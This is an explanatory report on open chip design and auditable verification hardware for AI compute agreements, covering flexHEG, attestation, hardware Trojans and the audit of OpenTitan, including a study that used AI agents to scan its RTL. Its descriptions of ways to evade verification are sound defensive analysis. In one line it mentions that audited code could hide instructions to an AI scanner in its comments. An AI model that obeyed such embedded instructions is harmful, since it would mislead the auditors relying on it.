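# Open chip design and auditable hardware for AI compute governance

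## What an auditable chip is and who would need one

An auditable chip is an integrated circuit that people other than its maker can check. They can read its design, repeat at least some of the steps that turned the design into silicon, and compare the finished chip with the design. Most chips allow none of this. The buyer gets a sealed package and a data sheet, and has to trust the manufacturer about the rest. That is usually good enough, but it may not be for a chip whose reports two rivals both have to believe. Several proposals to limit AI computing by agreement call for chips of that kind.

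Suppose two states, or two companies, agree not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing. The training takes place in data centres full of AI accelerators, which are processors, such as data-centre GPUs, built for training and running AI models. A verification chip beside or inside each accelerator reports on or limits what the accelerator does. The party whose computing is checked is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. Under a mutual limit, each party is both. As verifier, each worries that its rival has rigged the chip to under-count. As prover, it worries that the chip might leak details of its models or hide a switch that lets the rival turn off the data centre.

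*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two states cannot easily settle this by other means. Major powers hesitate to restrain themselves without credible assurance that their competitors will do the same. Opening their data centres to each other would provide that assurance, but it would also reveal secrets and might speed up the race. A neutral inspector who reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" would be ideal, but there is hardly anyone all the major powers would trust with the job. The paper proposes the flexHEG, which gives that role to an open-source verification chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that without some such assurance, each side may suspect the other of cheating and race ahead to avoid being left behind.

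The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Both rely on figures that developers supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical means of checking such figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

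There are ways to check compliance with an AI agreement without a verification chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and four call for verification mechanisms on the chip itself. Koopmanschap and Barten think a regime could, in the worst case, cut the power to a whole facility. Reliable monitoring of chips lets permitted work continue and has lower running costs, which makes an agreement easier for governments to accept.

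### Two examples of hardware-enabled governance

Hardware-enabled governance means using functions built into AI hardware to report on or limit what its owner does with it. One possible use is attesting to a training run. Ansari describes a scheme by Yonadav Shavit in which the accelerator's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The firmware computes a hash of each snapshot, a short string of symbols that changes completely if a single digit of the snapshot changes, and stores it where the prover can no longer rewrite it, such as on a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors later examine the logs of a sample of chips. In the technique Shavit builds on, the verifier can also rerun a segment of the training to check whether it leads from one snapshot to the next. Ansari classes this as plausible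 but still in need of research.

Reporting a chip's location is closer to use. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and measurements from several servers narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. The method assumes that nobody has copied the chip's signing key, because any computer near the server could use a copy to answer in the chip's place.

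Something similar is already on sale, in a setting where one party trusts the vendor. In late November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require specialised GPU cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. By early December its backers had secured it a place in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence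 checks a GPU's integrity through the company's own remote attestation service, with the help of reference manifests. An American auditor can accept that, but a Chinese auditor checking an American data centre under a treaty would have to take an American company's word for the result.

### How a device starts up and proves what it is running

Both examples rely on a root of trust, the small piece of hardware that holds a device's secret keys and on which its other security checks depend. According to Google's *OpenTitan* (2019), which announced an open-source design for such a chip, a root of trust in a server helps ensure that the machine starts with the right firmware, gives the machine a unique identity, protects keys even from someone with physical access, and keeps tamper-evident audit records.

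Secure boot is a procedure that checks each piece of a device's software before running it. When the power comes on, the processor runs a few instructions from read-only memory that the foundry (the company that manufactures the chip) built into the silicon. These instructions load the first piece of firmware from ordinary storage, compute its hash and check its digital signature. The firmware's publisher made the signature with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but not produce one. If the firmware differs at all from what the publisher signed, the device stops. Otherwise the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.

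Secure boot keeps unauthorised firmware off the device, but it does not show a verifier in another country what the device is running. Attestation does this through a signed statement from the device that identifies its hardware and firmware. During start-up, the root of trust records the hash of each piece of firmware it loads. The verifier sends a random number, and the root of trust signs it together with the recorded hashes, using a private key that should never leave the chip. The verifier checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of the firmware that both parties approved, and checks that the reply contains its random number, which rules out a recording of an earlier, honest answer. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has the main parts: keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot, and attestation reports that a protected environment on the server's main processor verifies.

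The verifier knows only that somebody with the right key signed the right hashes. A false report will still pass these checks if the circuit that computes the hashes differs from the one in the drawings, or if somebody kept a copy of the key at the factory. To rule that out, the verifier has to know how the chip was designed and made.

### From specification to installed chip

A very simple verification chip might count the operations that an accelerator performs and raise an alarm at an agreed limit. Its specification is a written document that defines what the chip counts, what happens at the limit, and which attackers the chip should withstand. It also requires that the count never go down.

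Engineers then write the RTL (register-transfer level), the source code of a digital chip. It describes registers, which hold numbers, and the rules for changing them at each tick of a clock. The counter becomes one register and a line of code that adds to it. The register would need 84 bits to count to 10^25.

Electronic design automation (EDA) software carries out most of the remaining steps. One program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The single line of addition becomes several hundred gates. Other programs place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. They follow the foundry's process design kit (PDK), a set of files that describe what its manufacturing process can make. Sending the finished layout to be manufactured is called tape-out.

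A mask maker, which may be the foundry itself, turns the layout into masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. The foundry uses the masks to print the patterns onto a silicon wafer layer by layer, producing many copies of the chip at once. A packaging firm cuts the wafer and seals each copy in a housing with electrical contacts. Someone then loads the keys and the firmware. Finally, the chip goes to a data centre, where technicians install it beside an accelerator.

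A hardware Trojan, a deliberate hidden change to the circuit, could enter at many of these points. In the counter, it might be a few gates that reset the sum whenever a certain pattern of data passes through. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer who used to work in the chip business, writes in bunnie studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* that he has edited masks himself and that chips are "surprisingly malleable" even after tape-out. He has also spent a decade dealing with fakes and undisclosed substitutions in supply chains. He notes that an attacker can buy a product, tamper with it and return it to the seller in its original box.

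The table sets out the usual situation for a commercial chip, before anybody adds special safeguards.

| Stage | What exists | Who normally sees it | Who could alter it unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A document of functions, limits and expected attackers | Customer and design team | An author who loosens or omits a requirement |
| RTL | Source code | Design team; suppliers see the blocks they sell | An engineer, or the supplier of a bought-in block |
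| Netlist | A file of gates and connections | Design team | Whoever controls the translating software or the computer it runs on |
| Layout | A file of shapes for every layer | Design team and foundry | Whoever controls the layout software; foundry staff after tape-out |
| Masks | Patterned plates | Mask maker and foundry | Staff at either |
| Wafer | A silicon disc with many copies of the chip | Foundry | Foundry staff, through other masks or changed process settings |
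| Package | A single chip in its housing | Packaging and test firms | Staff who swap the chip or add a second one |
| Keys and firmware | Secrets in the chip, programs in its memory | Chip vendor or its contractor | Whoever runs the loading equipment or holds the signing key |
| Installation | A chip on a board in a server | Shippers and the data-centre operator | Couriers, customs officials, warehouse workers, the operator |

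Anyone can inspect the stages in the upper rows of the table if the design files are published. From the masks downward, a verifier would need access to physical objects in somebody's building. Ansari puts the number of facilities for processes finer than 14 nanometres at fewer than two dozen in 2023. The stage at which a change is made also affects how a verifier might find it. A Trojan in the RTL or the production masks appears in every chip made from them, so a thorough examination of one chip could expose it. A swap in a warehouse may affect only one chip, and the verifier would have to examine that particular chip to find it.

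### Why a chip has no hash

Software passes through many hands too, and Huang asks why people nevertheless trust programs they have never read. The Linux kernel has more than 25 million lines of code, and almost no user checks any of them. Users rely on experts who do, and hashes let each user confirm that their copy matches the one the experts checked. Developers keep their code in systems such as Git, which hash each contribution together with the hashes of earlier ones, so nobody can change an old contribution unnoticed. If a project supports reproducible builds, an outsider can compile the published source and confirm that the result matches the distributed program bit for bit. The user's computer can check the program's hash again right before running it, which leaves an attacker very little time to alter the program after the check.

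Huang writes that there is no "hardware hash function" for chips, meaning no quick calculation that takes in a physical chip and yields a string its owner could compare with a published one. To check a modern chip, a laboratory has to either remove its layers one by one and image each with an electron microscope (delayering), or use an X-ray technique that needs, in his words, a "building-sized microscope". Delayering destroys the chip, so no chip in use has been checked that way. Even a complete published set of masks would not help an owner who cannot compare it with the chip in hand. Software checks have the same problem, because hardware computes the hashes and a malicious chip could report a good hash for bad code.

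Open source is necessary for trustable hardware but far from sufficient, according to the abstract of Huang's 2019 talk to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. This is more useful than his conclusion that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", by which he means that he has no inherent reason to trust either. That conclusion goes too far if taken literally, and he qualifies it himself by saying that an open design can embody a more correct and transparent intent.

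Huang's own remedy is to build simpler devices. Betrusted, a communication device he designed with two colleagues, handles text and voice chat, login codes and digital money, and has a keyboard that the owner can inspect by holding it up to a light. Its processor runs on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. The user can place the logic at random across the FPGA, so a foundry could not know in advance which cells to sabotage. The user can also inspect much of the configuration file like software. Huang wants the end user, not a central authority, to verify the device, generate its keys and seal it. This is harder to arrange between two states, because both are end users and neither would let the other seal the device alone.

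He was thinking of individuals who want private conversations. A state, unlike them, can post inspectors at a foundry, pick chips at random from a delivery and have a laboratory take them apart. The laboratory's findings are evidence about the chips left intact, provided that the selection was fair and nobody swapped the remaining chips afterwards. This evidence is weaker than a hash, which identifies the exact copy in use, but much stronger than anything an individual buyer can get.

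### Open design, open tools and verified silicon

When people call a chip "open", they may mean that the design is published, that the tools are published, or that the manufactured chip matches the design. Each can be true without the others.

If a chip's design is published, anyone can read the RTL and look for a Trojan or an honest mistake in the counter. Google's argument for OpenTitan, that outsiders can find problems early and that there is less need for blind trust, applies mainly to this kind of review. Reading the RTL would not reveal gates that a compromised design tool could add to the netlist.

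Published tools deal with that risk. In an open design flow, the tools, scripts and design files are all available, so the verifier can repeat the path from RTL to layout on its own computers and check whether the result matches. With proprietary EDA tools, it can at best examine the inputs and outputs. It may still be able to use equivalence checking, a mathematical comparison of two descriptions of a circuit, to prove that the gates compute the same function as the source code.

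Publishing a chip's design does not show that the manufactured chip matches it. To check that, someone has to inspect chips, watch their manufacture, or both, and then track them until they are installed in the server.

Betrusted's makers share its design, but the device runs on an FPGA whose silicon is closed, and when Huang wrote, configuring that FPGA still required a proprietary compiler. Conversely, a manufacturer could give a laboratory its confidential layout, and the laboratory could confirm that a sample of chips matches it, even if nobody outside the manufacturer had read the RTL. A verifier would then know that those chips match the layout, but not whether the design contains a Trojan.

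## Deciding what the chip must do and against whom

Auditors can only check a chip against its specification. If the specification leaves out a requirement, a chip that matches it exactly can still be useless to the prover or the verifier. Before anyone writes RTL, the two parties have to agree on what the verification chip should do and which attacks it should withstand.

### Recording, checking and blocking

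A verification chip can record what an accelerator runs, check the record against a rule, or stop the accelerator when it breaks the rule. Recording is the easiest of these jobs, and stopping the accelerator is the hardest.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a form of recording based on Shavit's snapshots, taken at random moments. The chip does little, because auditors do most of the checking. They therefore see the developer's code and data, and skilled engineers may need a long time to rule out a disguised training run. The developer could keep the logs on site and open them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Regulators could also receive the logs after a delay, when the methods in them are no longer new. Rival states would probably dislike both arrangements, since each would eventually read the other's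 code.

A chip that does the checking itself can report the result and keep the details private. This complicates even the simple counter from the previous section, because a large training run uses thousands of accelerators and their chips have to arrive at a common total. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with the label "3,000". If A's chip adds that figure to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by having each chip keep a separate entry for every accelerator whose work may have fed into its data. Each chip sends its list with its data. The receiving chip adds any accelerators missing from its own list and, where both lists have a figure for the same accelerator, keeps the higher one. A list covering a million accelerators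 would take up about 30 megabytes.

A developer could still cheat by saving a half-trained model and later loading it as if it were outside data. To prevent this, the chips would have to require an auditor's statement of where outside data came from, or delay loading it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

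Other rules require the chip to recognise what kind of work it is doing, for example whether a developer is using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A program could guess this from power use and traffic patterns, but it would sometimes flag permitted work. A developer who knew how the program decided could also adjust a forbidden workload until it passed. Keeping the program secret would help, but it is hard to keep secret from a state, and secrecy is impossible if the agreement depends on a published design. Petrie and Aarne prefer a check that works even when its design is public. The developer declares each operation, and the chip recomputes a random sample to see whether the declared operations took place. They expect this to need considerable research.

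Blocking changes the kind of attacker the chip has to face. For recording and checking, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough. A break-in leaves marks an inspector can find, and a prover who wants to look compliant will avoid leaving them. Marks won't deter a prover who has decided to break the agreement openly, so blocking requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects the break-in and disables the accelerator before the attacker gets through. Blocking also adds a danger for honest provers, because the chip might stop their accelerators when they have broken no rule.

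### The flexHEG proposal

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most detailed proposal for a chip that could do all three jobs. It consists of a verification chip, called the guarantee processor, and a secure enclosure around that processor, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory. In the version described by Petrie and colleagues, the processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions passing in either direction and some of the accelerator's internal state, and it encrypts and signs what leaves the enclosure. Blocking is optional. The owner alone could set the rules, or a group of states could set them through updates that several parties must approve.

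The enclosure might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes if someone drills through it. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure wipes the secret keys, including the one that signs reports. It can also destroy the accelerator, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses inside it. Petrie and Aarne keep the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can design and manufacture them.

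Three of the 25 listed requirements concern trust in the system itself. The system must contain no backdoors for secret surveillance or control, which protects the prover, and no deliberate security flaws that would let insiders get around the rules, which protects the verifier. Third parties must also be able to verify that it works as expected, since neither side would take the designer's word that the first two are met. These requirements are difficult to combine with the rest of the list, because the processor must also read the accelerator's data, control its use and accept new firmware, and a spy or saboteur would want the same abilities.

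The guarantee processor's speed also matters for auditing. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 192 streaming multiprocessors, blocks that do arithmetic in parallel. According to Petrie and Aarne, the guarantee processor would ideally be able to repeat the work of one of them, which takes about half a per cent of the GPU's computing power. That is enough for random checks. If a prover always falsifies the work of one multiprocessor, and the chip re-checks one at random at every step, each step has a 1 in 192 chance of catching the fraud. Over a thousand steps, the chance of missing it every time is about half a per cent.

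Half a per cent of a Blackwell's computing power is still a lot for a security chip. The H100, from the previous generation, can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second, and 1/192 of that is roughly ten trillion. Encrypting all the traffic on the fast links between neighbouring accelerators would take about another 3 per cent of an H100's computing power, though dedicated circuits might be more efficient. The processor also needs a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and enough memory for months of logs. Petrie and Aarne argue that it can be much easier to audit than an accelerator because it is smaller and simpler, but every increase in its workload reduces that advantage. They accept that a slower processor might be enough. It probably would be for the simple counter, but re-checking arithmetic requires a larger chip, which gives an auditor more to examine.

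### On the accelerator or beside it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, explains why a separate device may be easier to trust than the security features some of which accelerators already have. Using the existing features would be simpler. The paper draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification, each a set of methods that could, if fully developed, verify compliance without the others.

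One layer is on-chip and consists of security features inside the accelerator, such as secure boot. Two are off-chip. In the first, network taps sample the data that accelerators exchange and compare it with what the prover has declared. In the second, sensors measure things like power use, while trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues place the flexHEG mainly among the network taps. They expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done, whereas the layers that rely on people need little preparation but give uncertain results.

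On-chip features offer the clearest view of what an accelerator is doing, because nobody has to infer it from outside. But the same chip runs the AI workload and reports on it, and its designer is under pressure to make it fast and release it early, even if that weakens security. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's root-of-trust and confidential-computing technologies (the latter protect data while a chip is processing it). Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after production, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Under a treaty, the verifier may also distrust the company that designed the accelerator, and that company is unlikely to publish the whole design.

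The parties can choose the supplier of a separate device, keep its design simple and replace it without replacing the accelerator. This reduces the problem, but dedicated security chips also have a poor record. One expert interviewed said that researchers had broken every hardware security module, a device built only to protect keys, that they had obtained. A tap that captures all the traffic between accelerators would require changes to proprietary hardware next to them, and one placed further away would capture less. Off-chip methods also have a margin of error that could let a small amount of forbidden computing go undetected.

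Petrie and Aarne see advantages in putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator chip. An attacker would find it much harder to alter signals that never leave the silicon, and nobody could divert accelerators before the processor was added, because the same masks would print both. They suggest a compromise in which the processor is a separate block of the accelerator with a published design. Baker and colleagues note that, with this kind of arrangement, the verifier would have to confirm that the open root of trust is connected to the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. That requires examining at least some of the proprietary accelerator around it. For an agreement in the near future, a separate device looks like the better candidate for auditing, though it gives a less complete view.

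### What each party fears

Besides espionage and remote shutdown, the prover has to worry about sabotage, which could be subtle. Petrie and Aarne mention unpredictable errors that slow down a rival's research, in the manner of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The verifier has to worry about false reports and about a prover who bypasses the chip. A published design helps with each of these threats to a different extent.

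| Fear | What reviewers can look for in a published design | What they still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Circuits or firmware that send out more than the agreed reports | That the manufactured device has no additions and no other way to communicate |
| Sabotage | Hidden triggers, timers and ways to corrupt data | That nobody added them during design processing, manufacture or a firmware update |
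| Remote shutdown | Every condition under which the chip stops the accelerator | Who controls the keys, licences and updates |
| False reports | Counting errors and weak protection of the signing key | That the chip is genuine and nobody has a copy of its key |
| Bypass | Workloads that the rules fail to cover | That the chip is still connected and the prover has no unmonitored accelerators |

Reviewers have to read the rules as well as the circuits, because the rules can give someone the power to shut chips down. Petrie and colleagues want the tamper response to be self-contained, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They also suggest that the guarantee processor could block any accelerator that misses a regular firmware update, perhaps one every three months. Anyone able to withhold the update could then shut down a data centre without sending it a signal. Publication would reveal that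 power, but the parties would still have to decide who should have it.

The prover can get some protection against espionage without finding every backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest physically limiting how much the device can transmit, for example by keeping it off the internet. Even a malicious chip would then have trouble sending a model's weights out of the building. The same measure would block a sabotage command from outside, but not sabotage triggered by a timer already in the chip. The published design matters least for bypass, because even a perfect verification chip gives no information about an accelerator in a secret data centre. The verifier would also have to trace accelerators from the factory onwards.

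Review can also miss flaws. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose that rival states justify every design choice to each other, which would make it harder to include a choice with a hidden purpose. The most suspicious states might still insist on designing a new chip together. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's accelerators, since it would want them to be hard to open. This would not work for the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a flaw that restricts the rival's computing.

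### Domestic rules, export controls and treaties

How much of this a chip needs depends on who has to trust whom. A national regulator checking an AI company can often rely on the chip's manufacturer or on the cloud provider that runs the data centre. If the company wants to cheat, it has to do so quietly and with few people, since any employee could report it. Petrie and Aarne compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part. They think software running in the protected environments of existing processors may be secure enough here. The regulator can then rely on certification, inspections and the courts instead of a fully open chip. It would need more if the company designed its own accelerators, as Google does, because the chip's manufacturer would then be the company being checked.

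Under export controls, the exporting country's government is the verifier, and it can usually trust a manufacturer under its jurisdiction. The buyer, or a smuggler, has physical possession of the accelerator and can tamper with it undisturbed. The exporting government therefore needs tamper resistance more than a published design. The buyer has more reason to want openness, because a foreign government may be able to influence the chip. The exporting government does not legally need the buyer's consent, but the buyer could look for another supplier. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable verification might allow the United States to replace some country-wide bans with checks on how buyers use the chips.

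Petrie and colleagues expect export controls and demand for better protection of AI models to drive much of the early development. Chips developed for these purposes may be a poor basis for a treaty. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial security designs usually assume weaker attackers and that manufacturers cut corners on testing to release products sooner. A chip designed for export control would also tend to rely on the manufacturer that the other side of a treaty distrusts. A treaty may not always be necessary. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that if strict export controls and strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead, the US government could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while.

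A treaty between rivals requires the most auditability, since there may be no manufacturer that both sides trust. Either state could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert violation, and might also help design the system and leave a weakness in it, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser attack can defeat. The two sides would need an open design, evidence that the manufactured chips match it, and control over the chips afterwards. If the treaty also requires blocking, the chip has to withstand a state that openly puts thousands of experts to work on it. Petrie and Aarne believe that states could probably break the best enclosures available today, although the cost per device isn't publicly known. That cost matters because a state would have to defeat thousands of enclosures to train a forbidden model, while stealing a model may require opening only one device.

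Access to buildings can make up for some of what the chip cannot do. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count accelerators and install cameras. They also propose limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 accelerators, so that each group can run models for users but the groups cannot efficiently combine for a large training run. With these measures, a first treaty could require only a separate chip, in a tamper-evident enclosure, that records and checks but cannot stop the accelerator. The chip would have to observe the data without the data passing through it, because a chip that carries all the traffic can halt the accelerator by failing.

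## Auditing a published design: OpenTitan

OpenTitan is the best available test of how much outsiders can learn about a chip from its published design. It is a commercial product, and anyone can follow its development back to 2019. It already does some of what a verification chip has to do, including secure boot and attestation, although its designers did not intend it to monitor AI accelerators.

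Google had used other companies' root-of-trust chips since 2009. According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), the vendors gave it little or no access to the source code, and by 2014 Google had concluded that it needed its own design. Work on OpenTitan started in 2018, a year before its public launch. The partners include the Swiss university ETH Zurich, the disk-drive makers Seagate and Western Digital, and the Taiwanese chip company Nuvoton. lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, hosts the project.

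Nuvoton was making production chips by February 2025. On 4 March 2026, Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that Chromebooks containing the chips were on sale and that it expected to start using the chip in its data centres later that year. The Chromebook chip is called Earl Grey. A second design, Darjeeling, is a block for use inside a larger chip, and lowRISC (2026) reports that the chip designer Rivos has it in production.

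In July 2026 OpenTitan (2026) published its plans for a successor, Earl Grey 2. The new processor will support CHERI, a technology that prevents a large class of firmware bugs by confining each piece of software to its own part of the memory. The chip will also better protect signature schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. The partners plan to develop it in public until mid-2027.

### How the chip starts and identifies itself

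Earl Grey is a small computer with its own processor, memory and cryptographic circuits. The processor, Ibex, is a 32-bit design that runs at 100 megahertz and uses the open RISC-V instruction set. The chip contains two copies of Ibex that execute the same program in lockstep, and a circuit raises an alarm if their results differ. An attacker who flips a bit in one copy with a laser or a voltage spike will set off the alarm unless the other copy makes the same error.

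Ibex starts by running code in a 32-kilobyte read-only memory (ROM), which the foundry fills during manufacture and nobody can change afterwards. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes the next steps. At first, Ibex can execute only the ROM code, which looks up the public keys of the "Silicon Creator", the organisation that set up the chip at the factory and keeps that role for the chip's life. The ROM code uses these keys to check the signature on a second program, ROM_EXT. That program then checks the signature on the first piece of software belonging to the "Silicon Owner", whoever controls the device at the time, which can change during the chip's life.

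Separate cryptographic circuits compute hashes, encrypt data, generate random numbers and do the large-number arithmetic that signatures require. Another block, the key manager, prepares the keys for attestation. It combines a secret root key with information about the device and its ROM to produce a new secret, then repeats the process with the hash of each later program. Nobody can reverse these steps, and software cannot read the secrets inside the key manager. Changing the firmware changes the later secrets, so the chip has to issue a new certificate for the new key.

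A verifier checks a chain of such certificates. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the first certificate contains the hashes of the ROM and ROM_EXT and shows whether the chip's debugging functions are off. Either the Silicon Creator signs this certificate at the factory, or the chip signs it itself and the verifier looks it up in a registry of genuine devices. Even a verifier that has read the design carefully therefore has to trust the Creator or whoever runs the registry.

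The life-cycle controller prevents attackers from misusing the factory's test functions. Technicians testing a new chip need to halt the processor and read its memory, but an attacker could use the same functions to steal keys. The controller turns these functions off when the chip enters its production state. A manufacturer can turn them on again to examine a faulty chip, but OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* requires a secret token, and the hardware first erases the owner's data. A chip in the PROD_END state can never return to debugging. PROD_END is probably the safer choice for a verification chip, although it would also prevent inspectors from using the debugging functions on a suspect chip.

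The alert handler collects warnings from the other blocks. *Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a circuit that checks the ROM's contents. The circuit raises an alert if it receives a start signal when it is not waiting for one, which could mean that someone is tampering with the start-up. In serious cases, the chip shuts down its main functions until someone turns the power off and on again. If a verification chip of this kind could also block an accelerator, its designers would have to decide what happens to the accelerator during such a shutdown.

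### Specification and source code

An audit would start with the documents. OpenTitan publishes an explanation of how each block works, a test plan, a list of registers and a checklist. Reviewers can compare these with what the two parties want from the chip, and look for missing requirements or functions that nobody asked for. They have to select the production chip's documentation on the project's website, which by default describes the chip under development. The default documentation's account of secure boot uses the ML-DSA signature scheme, while the chips in Chromebooks use SLH-DSA. That account is also still a draft, with a reminder to expand the part on boot policy. A review of the specification cannot show whether the RTL follows it.

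To find out, someone has to read the RTL. OpenTitan has more than 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog, the language of both the design and most of the code that tests it. At an assumed pace of 100 lines an hour, one person would need about 4,500 hours, or more than two working years. Some of the code is also deliberately odd. OpenTitan's firmware, for example, represents "true" and "false" as hexadecimal 739 and 1d4 instead of 1 and 0. These values differ in eight binary digits, so an attacker who flips one digit cannot turn a "false" into a "true". A reader who does not know this may mistake a safeguard for an error or fail to notice where one is missing.

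MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, used AI agents to do this reading. One agent summarises the project's design and deliberate oddities. Others each examine a file for flaws, and a sceptical reviewer rejects claims the code does not support. Another agent then tries to write a test for each remaining claim that demonstrates the flaw without altering the design. One scan of 23,500 lines of Earl Grey's RTL cost $146 and reported five flaws. A scan of ROM_EXT cost $47 and reported three. OpenTitan's maintainers confirmed that all eight were security-relevant bugs they had not known about.

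The result is good evidence for publishing chip designs, because buyers of a proprietary chip could not have run these scans. It also shows how much earlier reviews can miss, since the project had by then been public for seven years and had more than 300 contributors. MacDonald and colleagues count a missing safeguard as a bug even if nobody has shown how to exploit it, so the eight bugs may not all be ways to break into the chip. They withhold the details while the maintainers work on fixes, so outsiders cannot yet tell from the paper whether the flaws are in chips already sold. Four of the five authors did the work while at Google, and people outside the project might have done less well, although the tool is public.

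If such a scan found nothing, that would be weak evidence that the design has no flaws. MacDonald and colleagues also tested the tool on 34 known bugs in the firmware of Caliptra, another open-source root of trust. It found 10 with one AI model and 17 with a more capable one. In five scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware with the less capable model, 16 of the 25 distinct problems appeared in only one scan. Repeating the scan with several models would help, but the tests could not reproduce physical effects or the behaviour of the whole chip, and some flaws depend on these.

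A treaty auditor would also look for sabotage, which is harder to find than honest mistakes. A saboteur could run the same scanner in advance and rewrite a hardware Trojan until the scanner missed it. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code contains no hidden instructions to the AI, for instance in its comments. An auditor could not assume that about a rival state's code, and would at least have to delete the comments before the scan.

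Human reviewers can use earlier bugs to decide where to look. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) classified 52.9 per cent of the bugs found in OpenTitan during the study period as security bugs, and the cryptographic blocks had the most. Most fixes changed one file and at most 30 lines, though that may partly reflect which bugs are easy to find. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) reports an experiment in which researchers put known kinds of bugs into two open processor designs and tried to detect them with industry tools and manual review. They missed some kinds completely, and bugs arising from interactions between several blocks were especially hard to find.

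### Tests and proofs

Outsiders can also run the design's RTL in a simulator on an ordinary computer, or much faster on an FPGA. OpenTitan publishes a version for Verilator, a free simulator, and another for an FPGA board. The project runs more than 40,000 tests a night, and Google says their coverage is above 90 per cent. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have executed and how many situations from a prepared list they have tried.

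Tests can easily miss a Trojan triggered by a rare event. If a Trojan resets the operation counter when a particular 64-bit number passes through the chip, testers trying a billion random numbers a second would need about 585 years on average to trigger it. A coverage report could still reveal the Trojan by showing that the code that resets the counter never ran during testing. A careful saboteur would therefore try to build the Trojan out of code that normal operation also uses.

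A formal proof covers every possible input. The auditor states a property, for example that the count never decreases from one clock tick to the next. A program then tries to prove the property from the RTL or to find a sequence of inputs that violates it. The Trojan with the 64-bit trigger would make this proof fail. Baker and colleagues note that formal verification is labour-intensive and difficult to apply to complex hardware, although AI may reduce the cost. For now, auditors would probably use it on small, critical blocks such as the counter and the life-cycle controller. Proofs also miss anything that nobody thought to state as a property, such as a counter that never goes down but ignores every second operation.

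Information-flow tracking helps auditors find leaks. The auditor marks a secret, such as a key, and follows it through the circuit to see where it could come out. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes how Meza and colleagues applied the technique to the controller of OpenTitan's one-time programmable memory, which stores keys and life-cycle states. They found a weakness, traced its source and wrote a patch, which the project accepted. The technique follows only the secrets the auditor has marked, and because it works on a model of the RTL, it cannot find leaks through a real chip's power use or radio emissions.

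### What only members can see

The public files omit some of what the project's own engineers have. In January 2026 lowRISC introduced bronze and silver memberships, which are cheaper than the existing gold level. Bronze members get the full verification reports, which show in more detail how thoroughly the team has tested each block. Silver members also get advanced settings for the design tools, instructions for building OpenTitan into a larger chip, and documents for security certification. Only gold members get the tape-out checklists and early warning of vulnerabilities.

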